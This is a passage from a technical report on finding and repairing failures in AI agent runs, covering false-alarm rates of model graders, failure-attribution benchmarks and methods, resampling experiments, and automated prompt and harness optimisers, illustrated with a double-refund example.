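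*Agentic CLEAR* (2026) uses a model to name recurring issues in its own words, then compares them with the issue types in TRAIL's fixed list. One issue, repeating failed steps instead of trying another strategy, fully matched one type and partly matched two others. An open-ended search can therefore describe one problem where a fixed list would have several. However, the names may change between searches, which makes an issue hard to track over time. Engineers can solve this by turning each new issue into a rule or a fixed grader question.

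The third method is to measure how unusual a run is. If a pattern occurs in a share f of runs, its surprise is −log₂ f bits. A pattern found in half of all runs has a surprise of 1 bit, and a second refund in the same run, which occurs in one run in 2,000, has a surprise of about 11 bits. An engineer can then read the most surprising runs first, without needing a list of behaviours to look for. However, rare behaviour is not necessarily harmful. If 100 harmless patterns each occur ten times a day, they produce 1,000 runs a day that are as surprising as the double refunds.

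Researchers still need known faults to test such methods. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes LumiMAS as a monitoring framework that combines system-wide anomaly detection with classification and a search for causes. *LumiMAS* (2025) explains that the failures it examined fall mostly into the first two groups in MAST, and that few concern checking the work. Its results are therefore weak evidence about faults like the refund agent's failure to check whether the first payment went through.

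### Why most alarms are false when faults are rare

Suppose the shop's engineers don't know about double refunds and ask a model grader whether each run contains anything the shop would object to. The grader flags 90% of double refunds and wrongly flags 1% of other runs. It therefore raises 9 true alarms and about 200 false ones a day:

9 / (9 + 200) ≈ 4%.

A second grader then checks the flagged traces. It keeps 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones.

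| Stage | Double refunds | Other runs | Share that are double refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 19,990 | 0.05% |
| Flagged by the first grader | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Kept by the second grader | 8.6 | 4 | 68% |

The second grader can be expensive because it reads only 209 traces. At Sauron's price, that costs about $44 a day instead of $4,200.

These results depend as much on how rare the fault is as on how good the grader is. In Sanayei and colleagues' test, half of the runs were faulty, so about 98% of Sauron's alarms were real. With the same error rates, it would raise about 10 true and 400 false alarms a day on the refund agent's traffic, so only 2.4% would be real. The number of false alarms also grows with the number of traces. In a collection as large as the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned in 2026, even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce about 48,000 false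 alarms.

Alarms may still help an engineer discover a fault even when most of them are false. An engineer who reads the first grader's 209 alarms in random order will find a double refund after an average of about 21 traces, or 42 minutes. The rule about refunds and prices can then find the rest. A system that blocks payments automatically needs a much higher share of real alarms, because each false alarm would delay an honest customer's refund.

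False alarms also tend to repeat. If 150 of the 200 come from the same harmless pattern, one clearer sentence in the grader's instructions may remove most of them.

### When two graders share a blind spot

The 68% figure holds only if the two graders make independent errors. Suppose that 20 of the 200 false alarms come from customers who returned two items from one order and correctly received two refunds, and that both graders wrongly flag these cases. The second grader then keeps all 20, plus 2% of the other 180, which leaves about 24 false alarms instead of 4. The share of alarms that are real falls from 68% to 27%.

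Faults that both graders miss are harder to notice. Engineers sometimes estimate the number of faults from the overlap between two graders. If one finds *a* faults, the other finds *b*, and they have *c* in common, the estimated total is *ab/c*. Suppose both graders read 100 days of traces containing 1,000 double refunds, and both miss the 300 whose traces lack the word "timeout". Each finds 90% of the other 700, or 630, and they have 567 in common. The estimate is 630 × 630 / 567 = 700, so the engineers would have no sign of the 300 that both graders missed.

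Sanayei and colleagues found a blind spot of this kind. Some of the faults they planted were silent write failures, in which the agent tried to save something but the data didn't change. Even with the full trace, the graders Autorubric and Gandalf flagged clean runs more often than these faulty ones, by 20 and 10 percentage points respectively. Sauron, which compared the recorded actions with the final data, flagged every faulty run and no clean ones. Adding another grader that reads the trace in the same way as Autorubric and Gandalf would not have helped.

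Using a model from another company does not guarantee independence either, as the high agreement among Gao and colleagues' three models suggests. It is safer to give the second grader different evidence, such as the payment company's list of completed payments in the case of the double refund.

Engineers can check whether the two graders' errors overlap by using traces with known answers. If the second grader flags 2% of all clean traces but 12% of the clean traces that the first grader wrongly flagged, their errors aren't independent, and 12% is the figure to use in the calculation.

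### Testing a detector on known faults

To learn a detector's error rates, engineers need traces whose faults they already know. Moshkovich and colleagues published ABBench for this purpose. It contains the 30 calculator traces described earlier, 7 of which have no issues. Each trace comes with a reference answer that contains a map of the trace's tasks, a summary with metrics and failure counts, and a description of each failure. The failures are of four types: a violated instruction, input that a module can't process, a failed validation check, and the rejection of a correct result.

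IBM's own analysis tool, TAMAS, matched the reference summary in 18 of 30 cases (60%). It returned empty maps and zeros for traces whose original input contained a syntax error. It also can't detect wrongly rejected results, and it didn't flag the run in which the calculator's checking module rejected a correct intermediate result. The team noticed this failure and added it to the reference.

That correction made the reference more accurate, but such corrections can also make a reference depend on the tool under test, because people are more likely to find a missing failure where they are already checking the tool's output. IBM researchers built the calculator, the benchmark and the tool, so the result is weak evidence of how TAMAS would perform on another company's agent.

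The benchmark is also small. With 18 matches in 30, the 95% confidence interval for the match rate runs from about 42% to 75%. The false-alarm rate is even less certain, because the benchmark has only seven clean traces. A detector that wrongly flags 35% of clean traces has a 5% chance of flagging none of the seven (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). On the refund agent's traffic, that detector would raise about 7,000 false alarms a day. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean traces.

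It also helps to compare a detector with a trivial one. A program that flagged every trace in ABBench would catch all 23 flawed runs, and 77% of its alarms would be correct. On the refund agent's traffic, a program that flagged nothing would be right about double refunds 99.95% of the time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that a GPT-4o grader did worse on TRAIL than a program that always picks the middle step, though this was a test of locating errors and GPT-4o is an old model.

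The refund agent's engineers could build a better test from their own traces by taking 300 clean runs, adding a second payment to a copy of each, and running the detector on all 600. This would measure how often the detector misses that fault and how often it flags a clean run, but the engineers can plant only faults they have already thought of.

### Estimating what the detector missed

To find out what a detector misses, people have to read some of the traces it didn't flag. If they read a random sample of n out of N unflagged traces and find m faults, they can estimate the total number of missed faults as N × m/n.

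Suppose a grader looks for misleading messages to customers and correctly flags 100 a day, leaving about 19,800 traces a day unflagged. Engineers read 300 of the unflagged traces and find 6 misleading messages, which suggests that the grader misses about 396 a day and catches only 20%. Because the sample contains just six, the true figure could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, but even at 35% the grader would miss most cases.

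Random samples are much less useful for rare faults. The detector in the screening example misses one double refund a day, and a daily sample of 300 traces has a 1.5% chance of including it. Even if the sample contained no faults, there could still be almost 200 a day by the earlier rule of thumb.

The engineers can do better by sampling suspicious traces more heavily. Suppose 40 of the day's runs had a payment timeout, and the detector flagged 9 of them as double refunds. If the engineers read the other 31, they will find the one double refund it missed. They should still add a small random sample of everything else, as with stored traces.

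Human readers miss faults too. The engineers can measure how often by mixing 20 traces with known faults into the sample without telling the readers which they are. If the readers find 16, they catch about 80% of such faults, and the engineers should divide the number of faults found in the rest of the sample by 0.8 to estimate the total there.

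## Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run, so that engineers can decide what to repair. Researchers define the responsible step in two ways, which can lead to different repairs.

### Two definitions of the responsible step

Suppose the refund agent writes a plan before it pays. Counting only the model's own actions, the run with the double refund then has six steps:

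1. It requests the order record.
2. It writes a plan: read the policy, pay the refund, try again if the payment fails, write to the customer. The plan omits a check of whether a payment has gone through.
3. It requests the refund policy.
4. It requests a refund of €40. The service pays, but the harness reports a timeout.
5. It requests the refund again, and the service pays another €40.
6. It tells the customer that the refund has gone through.

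The more common definition is the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, state it formally. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let R[t] be the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step t. Then the responsible step is

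t* = min { t : Z(R[t]) = 0 }.

By this definition, the plan at step 2 caused the failure. If the plan had included a payment check, the agent would have found the first payment. Correcting step 5 would also have prevented the double refund, but step 2 comes earlier.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the point of no return, the earliest step after which every continuation fails. If R≤t is the run up to and including step t, and C is a continuation, then

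t* = min { t : Z(R≤t + C) = 1 for every possible C }.

By this definition, the repeated payment at step 5 is responsible. After step 2, the agent could still have checked the first payment, even though no plan told it to. After step 5, the agent has no tool to recover the extra €40.

Engineers who blame step 2 would change the instructions so that every plan includes a payment check. If they blame step 5, they would add a block in the payment tool, such as an idempotency key, to stop a second payment for the same refund. The block is the safer repair here because it still works when the agent doesn't follow a good plan. But many failures can't be prevented by blocking a single action. If a research agent misreads a web page early on and bases its whole answer on the mistake, engineers have to improve how the agent reads pages.

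Chen and colleagues also take each agent's job into account. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it, they blame the verifier's step, because the system could have recovered until then. Under the other definition, the cause would be the agent that invented the fact.

### Who&When and its successors

Most attribution studies use Who&When, a benchmark introduced in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs on research and assistance tasks. The algorithm-generated part has 126 runs from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, and the hand-crafted part has 58 runs from Magentic-One, a team of agents that people designed. Experts discussed each run until they agreed on the responsible agent and the earliest correctable step.

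The benchmark measures agent accuracy, the share of runs for which a method identifies the right agent, and step accuracy, the share for which it identifies the exact step. If a policy agent acts at steps 2 and 9 and makes the decisive mistake at step 2, an answer of "step 9" is correct for the agent but wrong for the step. The refund agent works alone, so agent accuracy on its runs would always be 100%, and only step accuracy is informative.

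Who&When has only 184 runs. *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 failed runs, which its developers made by replaying successful runs exactly up to some step and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, the developers kept a run only if the error made it fail. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but the errors are artificial.

*Fine-MFA* (2026) uses 270 real failures of agents that operate computer screens or simulated robots. In 145 of them, the text of the trace isn't enough to locate the fault, so engineers who run such agents need to store the images too.

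### Questions, graphs and trained models

The simplest method is to show a language model the trace and ask which step caused the failure. This barely worked in 2025. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o, given the whole trace at once, did no better than picking a step at random.

Other methods first have a model turn the trace into a causal graph. In Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, the model finds the step where the failure became visible. It draws an arrow from each step that produced a piece of information to each step that used it, and follows the arrows backwards from the failure. It then works forwards, marking where errors entered, spread or disappeared. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat the same unsuccessful attempt. From these searches EMFA gets up to four candidate causes, and the model judges which repair would have prevented the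 failure. EMFA doesn't rerun the agents, so even this last check is only the model's judgement about text.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, CHIEF. It divides a run into subtasks, writes acceptance criteria for each, then concentrates on the subtasks that don't meet them. On the hand-crafted runs, it used about 55,000 tokens per run, compared with 22,000 for reading the trace once.

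A third option is to train a small model to find the step that caused the failure. Zhu and colleagues trained StepFinder, which turns each step into an embedding, on about 4,200 failed runs that a language model wrote. It takes 0.6 seconds per algorithm-generated run, compared with 2.9 seconds for the fastest method that prompts a language model.

The table gives step accuracy on Who&When. FAMAS reruns the failed task many times and looks for steps that occur mostly in failed runs.

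| Method | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 15.1% | 4.6% |
| Direct question, GPT-4o | 11.9% | 2.9% |
| Direct question, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Direct question, Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Direct question, Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Graph, CHIEF with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| Graph, EMFA with GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Trained model, StepFinder | 29.6% | 23.0% |
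| Repeated runs, FAMAS (given the correct answer) | 23.8% | 41.4% |

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for GPT-5.6 and Claude. A graph greatly improved GPT-4o's accuracy, but current models without a graph do about as well as GPT-4o with one. It is unclear whether a graph would also help current models, since neither graph study tested GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.

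Small differences in the table mean little. Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply that they tested on 63 algorithm-generated and 28 hand-crafted runs, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on the hand-crafted part is only one run. For 10 correct answers out of 28, the 95% confidence interval is 21% to 54%. FAMAS has the highest score on the hand-crafted part, but it needs the task's correct answer and used about 432,000 tokens per run.

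Even the best methods identify the wrong step about half the time on short runs and more often on long ones. They are more useful for shortlisting steps. StepFinder's three top-ranked steps included the one that caused the failure in 60% of algorithm-generated runs and 30% of hand-crafted ones.

### When a trained model learns the benchmark

Trained models often do much worse on unfamiliar systems. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trained model that found the right step in 63.3% of 790 test runs similar to its training data, but in 20.1% of runs on Who&When without further training. Adding its predictions to the prompt as hints still raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's step accuracy on Who&When from 22.3% to 43.5%.

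A high score may also come from a flaw in the benchmark. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs of one agent in *Who&When Pro*. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the injected error because of how the developers had resumed the run. Picking the last step with reasoning therefore found the error in 99.7% of these runs, without any understanding of the task.

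Xu and Gao then trained judges on these runs, and the judges scored 99.7% to 100%. When the researchers filled the later steps with plausible reasoning but left the error in place, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which did not have this training, lost at most 9 points.

The ranking of methods can also reverse between artificially injected errors and natural failures. On a different benchmark, Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple word-based classifier that saw only one step at a time. The classifier found 66% of injected errors and GPT-4.1 found 48%, but on natural failures the classifier found 20% and GPT-4.1 found 55%. Most of the natural failures came from a different kind of task, which may explain part of the reversal. Engineers choosing a method should still test it on natural failures of their own system, since those are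 what they have to repair.

A better test of an attribution method is whether its output improves a system's performance. *AgenTracer* (Zhang et al., 2026) gave the output of a trained attribution model to existing multi-agent systems as feedback, and the systems' performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2%.

### What complete records add

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the prompt it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from these records. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems, including a single agent that repairs software. It stores the full input of every model call, the tool logs and each system's design.

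With complete records, Chen and colleagues' best method that only read the trace identified the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. With outputs alone, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. The 76% improvement they report in step accuracy is relative; the absolute gain is 13 percentage points. Removing only the inputs lowered step accuracy to 19%, so most of the gain came from including each agent's inputs in the record.

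The researchers had also given the method the correct answer to each task. Without these answers, step accuracy fell from 30% to 26%. An agent in operation has no such answers to check against, although for refunds the payment company's list of completed payments serves the same purpose.

Early mistakes were much harder to find in one of the systems, Magentic-One, where step accuracy was 8% for faults in the first third of a run and 52% for faults in the last third. A bad plan may have no visible effect until many steps later, when a search fails or two results conflict. When a model identifies a late step as the cause, engineers should therefore check the steps that led up to it.

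### Signals inside the model

Zheng and colleagues asked in October 2026 whether models fail at attribution because they lack the information or because they don't express it. They tested seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each step in a trace and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on that activity to tell the faulty step from the others.

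| Seven small models | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three ways of asking | 11–24% | 4–18% |
| Linear probe | 37–48% | 18–29% |
| Grafting | 22–38% | 11–29% |

The probe found the faulty step more often than the models' own answers did, for every model and on both parts of the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode information about the faulty step that doesn't appear in their answers. To use this information, they developed grafting, which identifies the parts of the model that attend most to the faulty step and passes a signal from them to the parts that determine the answer. Grafting improved the answers without changing the models' weights.

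The probe had an advantage, however, because it learned from labelled failures and the model that was questioned did not. As with Xu and Gao's classifier, some of the probe's accuracy may come from patterns in the benchmark, such as where errors usually occur. Both methods also need access to a model's internal activity, which companies don't provide for closed models. For now, the study is more useful to researchers than to the refund agent's engineers, who can get better results by asking GPT-5.6 Terra.

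### Resampling from a chosen step

All of these methods except FAMAS rely on judgements about a finished trace. Resampling tests by experiment whether a suspected step caused the failure. The engineer restarts the run several times from a chosen step, with or without an edit, and lets the agent continue. Anthropic has also used this method to investigate incidents.

To test step 2 of the refund agent's run, the engineers need a simulated payment service that responds to the first request by making the payment and then timing out. They keep the run up to and including the plan and have the agent generate 20 continuations. Then they add a payment check to the plan and have it generate 20 more. A continuation succeeds if the customer receives exactly €40.

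| Continuations from step 2 | Successes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 6 of 20 (30%) | 15% to 52% |
| Plan with a payment check | 18 of 20 (90%) | 70% to 97% |

The refund agent handles three timeouts out of four correctly across all its plans, but only 30% of them when its plan is to try again, as it was here. If a quarter of its plans omit the check, the overall rate of repeated payments after a timeout is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 10% = 25%, as before.

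The unedited continuations are essential because the original run shows that this plan can fail, but not how often. If the original plan had succeeded in 17 of 20 tries, the failed run would have been mostly bad luck, and 18 successes with the corrected plan would be no evidence that the correction helped. The unedited continuations also help detect differences between the test and real operation. If the engineers forgot to simulate the timeout, nearly all 40 continuations would succeed, and the unexpected success of the unedited ones would reveal the mistake.

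Twenty tries on each side are enough to show that the correction helps, but not to measure precisely how much. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 4,000 such tests. The measured improvement is 60 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 30 to 77. If the correction had raised successes only from 14 to 18 out of 20, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The engineers would need about 60 tries on each side to reliably detect an improvement from 70% to 90%.

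If investigators test every step and choose the one with the largest gap, that gap will probably be an overestimate, because it may be the largest partly by chance. They should repeat the test for that step with fresh tries.

### Measuring where the chance of success falls

Engineers can also resample from every step without edits and plot how the chance of success changes. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for 47 failed runs of a coding agent that used the open model Qwen3.6-27B, generating an average of 331 continuations per run. They defined the point of no return as the first step from which they could be 95% confident that the chance of success stayed at or below 15%. With their formula, that level of confidence requires 16 failures in a row.

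Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, were then asked to name the first mistake in each run. In 66% of the cases where a model named a step, the measured chance of success didn't fall at that step. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest fall. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

These labels were a poor guide to when to abandon a run and start over. Doing so at the point chosen using resampling raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, whereas doing so at the step a model labelled lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

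A step can be worth repairing even if the chance of success doesn't fall there. Suppose the refund agent wrote the same faulty plan every time. Its chance of success after a timeout would be 30% both before and after step 2, but correcting the plan would still raise it to 90%. Resampling without edits shows where a run became worse than the agent's usual behaviour. Engineers have to edit the step to find out whether the usual behaviour is itself the problem.

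Shen and colleagues' results also apply only to tasks that the agent sometimes gets right, because its chance of success can't fall on a task it never solves. Of their 150 tasks, the agent solved 77 in all eight attempts and 28 in none.

Resampling also takes too much compute to use on every step of every failure. A sensible compromise is to have a model suggest a few steps and then test those with edits. Chen and colleagues tried something similar by rerunning the system to check suspected steps, which raised step accuracy only from 30% to 33%. The gain may be small partly because they scored the results against experts' labels, so a rerun that correctly contradicted an expert counted as an error.

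### How a resampling test can mislead

Small inaccuracies in simulated tools can change the result of a continuation. The engineers can't send real payments in a test, so they have to simulate the payment service. Suppose the simulated service accepts a payment but doesn't record it where the agent can look it up. The agent follows the corrected plan, finds no record of the payment and pays again, so a good repair appears not to work.

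A simulation can also make a repair look better than it is, if the simulated record always updates at once but the real one lags behind. This lag matters because, in Li's experiments described earlier, frontier models duplicated an action in 56% of episodes in which the first request was still on its way.

Shen and colleagues reduced this risk by rebuilding the computer environment step by step and comparing every output with the original. They discarded any run that differed in more than details such as timestamps, which left 70 of 94. This works for software on one machine, but engineers can't restore an outside service, such as a payment company's servers, to an earlier state. They can replay the service's recorded replies as long as the agent makes the same requests. When the agent makes a new request, they have to simulate the reply.

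The edit can also introduce something other than the correction. If the engineers insert "IMPORTANT: never pay twice, check the ledger first", the agent may succeed because of the emphasis, or because it can infer from the sentence what is being tested. An ordinary plan wouldn't contain that sentence, so the result is weak evidence of how the agent would act on one. It is better to use an edit that the model could have written, which the engineers could get by generating 50 plans from the same point and choosing one that includes a payment check.

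They should also try a control edit, such as a reworded plan that still omits the check. If this also raises the success rate, something other than the check is responsible. Xu and Gao used the same kind of control to test whether judges relied on the wording of a faulty step. They reworded both that step and a different one, then compared the effects.

### Failures with several causes

Both definitions assume that one step is responsible, but some failures have several causes. Suppose the harness also repeats every timed-out payment automatically. If the engineers correct only the plan or only the harness, the other still causes a second payment, so no step meets the definition of the earliest correctable step. The engineers would have to test the two corrections separately and together. With five suspected causes there are 32 combinations, so they would need to choose which to test.

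*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers another definition for joint causes, which selects the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This works when each correction helps a little, such as when two errors each make an answer less accurate. It doesn't help with the two sources of repeated payments, because correcting only one of them doesn't reduce the failure at all.

Shen and colleagues divide responsibility among the steps instead. If V(t) is the chance of success after step t, and V(0) is the chance at the start, then

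share of step t = (V(t − 1) − V(t)) / V(0).

In a failed run, the shares of responsibility add up to 100%. In the simulated test, the refund agent's chance of success is 75% at the start, 30% after the faulty plan and 0% after the repeated payment. The plan therefore has 60% of the responsibility and the repeated payment 40%.

These shares depend on the test conditions. In operation, the payment service times out in only 1 task of 500. At that rate, the chance of success would still be 99.86% after the faulty plan, and would fall to 30% when the timeout occurred. About 70% of the responsibility would then belong to step 4, where the agent did nothing wrong. Both calculations are correct, but the simulated test is more useful to engineers who can change the plan but not the payment service.

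Gradual failures may be common. In Shen and colleagues' study, about two-thirds of the models' labels were for runs in which no single step accounted for half of the loss. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) reports that in 12 of 100 failed runs, the agent hadn't caused the failure at all. An attribution method that must always name one of the agent's steps will be wrong in such cases.

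Scoring is harder when more than one agent can be at fault. Xu and Gao examined a benchmark that asks for all the faulty agents in a conversation. A program that blamed every agent, which wouldn't help anyone narrow down the cause, got an F1 score of 49%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50%. But it named exactly the right set of agents in only 1.5% of conversations, compared with 21% for GPT-4.1.

### Disagreement between annotators

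People often disagree about which step caused a failure. In Chen and colleagues' first round of labelling, the experts' agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. The experts settled uncertain cases by discussion, so the published labels look more certain than their first judgements were.

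Shen and colleagues had a software engineer and Claude Opus 5.5 independently label the step that caused the failure in each of 30 failed runs. The two chose the same step in 15 runs. The researchers then tested 10 of the engineer's chosen steps by resampling and found no fall in the chance of success at 5 of them. A method with 50% step accuracy may therefore be closer to human performance than it sounds, though agreement with a human doesn't make a label correct.

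Annotators sometimes disagree because they are careless or lack information, and sometimes because they define the cause of a failure differently. One annotator could blame the refund agent's plan and another its repeated payment, and both would be right by their own definitions. Annotators should agree on a definition before they start, and write down the correction they have in mind, such as "add a payment check to the plan", so that engineers can test it by resampling.

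## Using automated optimisation to correct what was found

Once engineers know what caused a failure, they can write a fix themselves or use an optimiser, a program that proposes changes to an agentic system, scores them and keeps the better ones. The choice of which part of the system to change is important in both cases.

### Which part to change

| Part | What speaks for changing it | Main drawback | Possible change to the refund agent |
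|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Quick, and can cover cases that are hard to define in code | The model may not follow it | Ask for a payment check after a timeout |
| Tool descriptions and replies | The model reads them when it needs them | The model may still misread them | Replace "timeout" with "no reply, payment may have gone through" |
| Workflow | Can make a step compulsory | Extra steps add delay and cost | Have a separate agent check the payment |
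| Memory | Removes misleading lessons from earlier tasks | New entries can bring them back | Delete notes saying that a retry worked |
| Harness code | Works the same way in every run | A mistake can affect every run | Send a request identifier with each refund |
| Model weights | Can improve many behaviours at once | Needs many runs and access to the weights | Train the model on simulated timeouts |

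In the resampling test described earlier, the agent repeated the payment after only 10% of timeouts when its plan included a payment check. With 40 payment timeouts a day, a prompt that made the agent include this check in every plan would cut double refunds from 10 a day to 4.

The idempotency key described earlier would prevent all ten, whatever the model's plan. This works only if the harness builds the key from facts that stay the same between attempts, such as the order, the item and the complaint. If it generates a new key for each call, the service will treat the repeat as a new refund. Liu and Lu found that a small change in wording can affect whether the model reuses the right key, so leaving the choice to the model is also risky. The key doesn't prevent other mistakes, such as refunding the wrong amount, so the agent still needs a good prompt.

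Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, compared text and code repairs for a coding agent that often stopped without testing its work. The text repair added a prompt rule against stopping with an empty or untested change. The agent then solved 1 of 40 held-out tasks, down from 2. On the 20 tasks from an unfamiliar codebase, the number of runs that ended without a tested change rose from 3 to 6. The code repair included an edit that blocked the agent from stopping until its change had passed a test. With this repair, the agent solved 16 of 40 tasks, and every run on the unfamiliar codebase ended with a tested change. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of enforcing the rule in code, because the code repair also shortened the agent's history and improved its tools, and the search for it used 100 runs, compared with 24 for the text repair. It does show that a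 written rule can fail to prevent the behaviour it prohibits.

### The general procedure

Most optimisers follow roughly this procedure:

```
current = the system in use
history = empty

repeat until the budget of runs is spent:
    traces   = run current on a batch of search tasks
    cause    = diagnose the failures in traces, using history
    proposal = copy of current with an edit aimed at cause
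    run proposal on the same batch
    if proposal scores higher than current:
        run proposal on the validation tasks
        if it also scores at least as well as current there:
            current = proposal
    add the edit, its traces and its scores to history

run current once on the test tasks and report the result
```

The optimiser reads traces from the search tasks, uses only the scores from the validation tasks, and has no access to the test tasks until the end. Because the validation scores are used to choose which edits to keep, they tend to overstate how well the result performs, and only the test tasks give an unbiased estimate.

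The engineers would have to choose the refund agent's search tasks carefully, because a random batch of 20 real tasks has only a 4% chance of including a payment timeout, and the optimiser would almost never encounter the fault. They could plant a timeout in half of the tasks and leave the rest ordinary, so that an edit that helps with timeouts but disrupts normal refunds loses points.

### GEPA, an optimiser for prompts

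Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser that edits only prompts. A system may contain several model calls with a prompt for each, and GEPA revises one prompt at a time:

1. It divides the training tasks into a feedback set and a selection set, and scores the original system on every selection task.
2. It picks one version of the system from those found so far, and one prompt in that version.
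3. It runs the version on a few feedback tasks and collects the traces, the scores and any text from the grader, such as a compiler's error message.
4. A language model reads this material, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
5. GEPA runs the new version on the same few tasks. If the average score rises, it adds the version to its collection and scores it on the whole selection set.
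6. When the budget runs out, it returns the version with the best average on the selection set.

In step 2, an optimiser that always edits the version with the best average score can lose useful fixes. Suppose one version of the refund agent succeeds on 90 of 100 selection tasks but fails whenever a payment times out, while another succeeds on only 80 but handles every timeout. The optimiser would abandon the second version. GEPA instead finds the best versions for each task. It discards any version that another equals or beats on every task and beats on at least one, then picks one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more tasks. On four benchmarks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the version with the best average.

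Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks covering mathematics, question answering, fact checking, instruction following and privacy. They compared it with other prompt optimisers, including MIPROv2 and TextGrad, and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights to make its better attempts more likely.

| Average score on six benchmarks | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
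|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| GEPA with merging | 52.4 | 66.4 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100, mostly to score prompt versions rather than to learn from traces. But GRPO did better on a set of competition mathematics problems, raising Qwen3 8B's score from 27% to 38%, while GEPA raised it to 32%. Changing the weights, as GRPO does, may work better when the model lacks a skill that instructions can't supply.

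The last row of the table shows the results when GEPA also combined prompts from different versions. This helped GPT-4.1 Mini slightly, but it lowered Qwen3 8B's score on the instruction-following benchmark from 38.6% to 28.2%, below its score of 36.9% without optimisation. Engineers therefore have to test combined edits as well, because they can fail even when each edit works on its own.

### Meta-Harness, a search over harness code

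GEPA could reword the refund agent's instructions, but it couldn't add a request identifier, because that requires a code change. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lets an optimiser rewrite the harness itself. The optimiser keeps a folder with the code, scores and complete traces of every harness tried. In each round, a coding agent (Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6) searches this folder for the causes of failures and writes new harnesses. A program checks that they run, scores them on the search tasks and adds the results to the folder. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

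One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, far more than fits into a prompt, so the agent has to choose what to read. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files per round. To test whether the agent needed this much material, Lee and colleagues repeated the search on a text-classification task with less information.

| Information available to the coding agent | Median harness | Best harness |
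|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Summaries could not replace the traces, probably because they left out the details that explained the failures. A company that stores only summaries of its agents' runs may make later repairs harder.

These percentages come from the search tasks. On separate test tasks, the chosen harness scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best human-designed harness, and added less than a quarter as much text to the prompt. In mathematics, the search produced a method for finding similar solved problems. This method raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search. However, it beat an ordinary keyword search by only 1.3 points.

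The evidence is weaker for agents that work at a command line. On TerminalBench-2, the discovered harness solved 76.4% of tasks with Opus 4.6, while Terminus-KIRA, a harness designed by people, solved 74.7%. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for the harness and to score it, because they considered the benchmark too small to divide. They looked for signs that the harness contained answers to particular tasks, but that check can't detect a harness that suits only those 89 tasks.

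### Gains that disappear on new tasks

An optimiser can seem to succeed even if none of its edits helps. Suppose it tries 60 harnesses on 50 tasks, and each harness has a 50% chance of succeeding on each task. The best harness will score about 66% by chance. Engineers who report that score will claim a 16-point gain that doesn't exist.

Edits can also fit the search tasks too closely. An optimiser that reads one failed refund for a kettle may add a rule about kettles that helps only on that task. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) measured how much of the gain from harness optimisation carries over to held-out tasks. Gains were generally smaller there than on the search tasks, and in four settings the optimised harness did worse than the original. Overfitting explained most of the gain on two benchmarks, but more of it carried over on the software benchmark SWE-bench.

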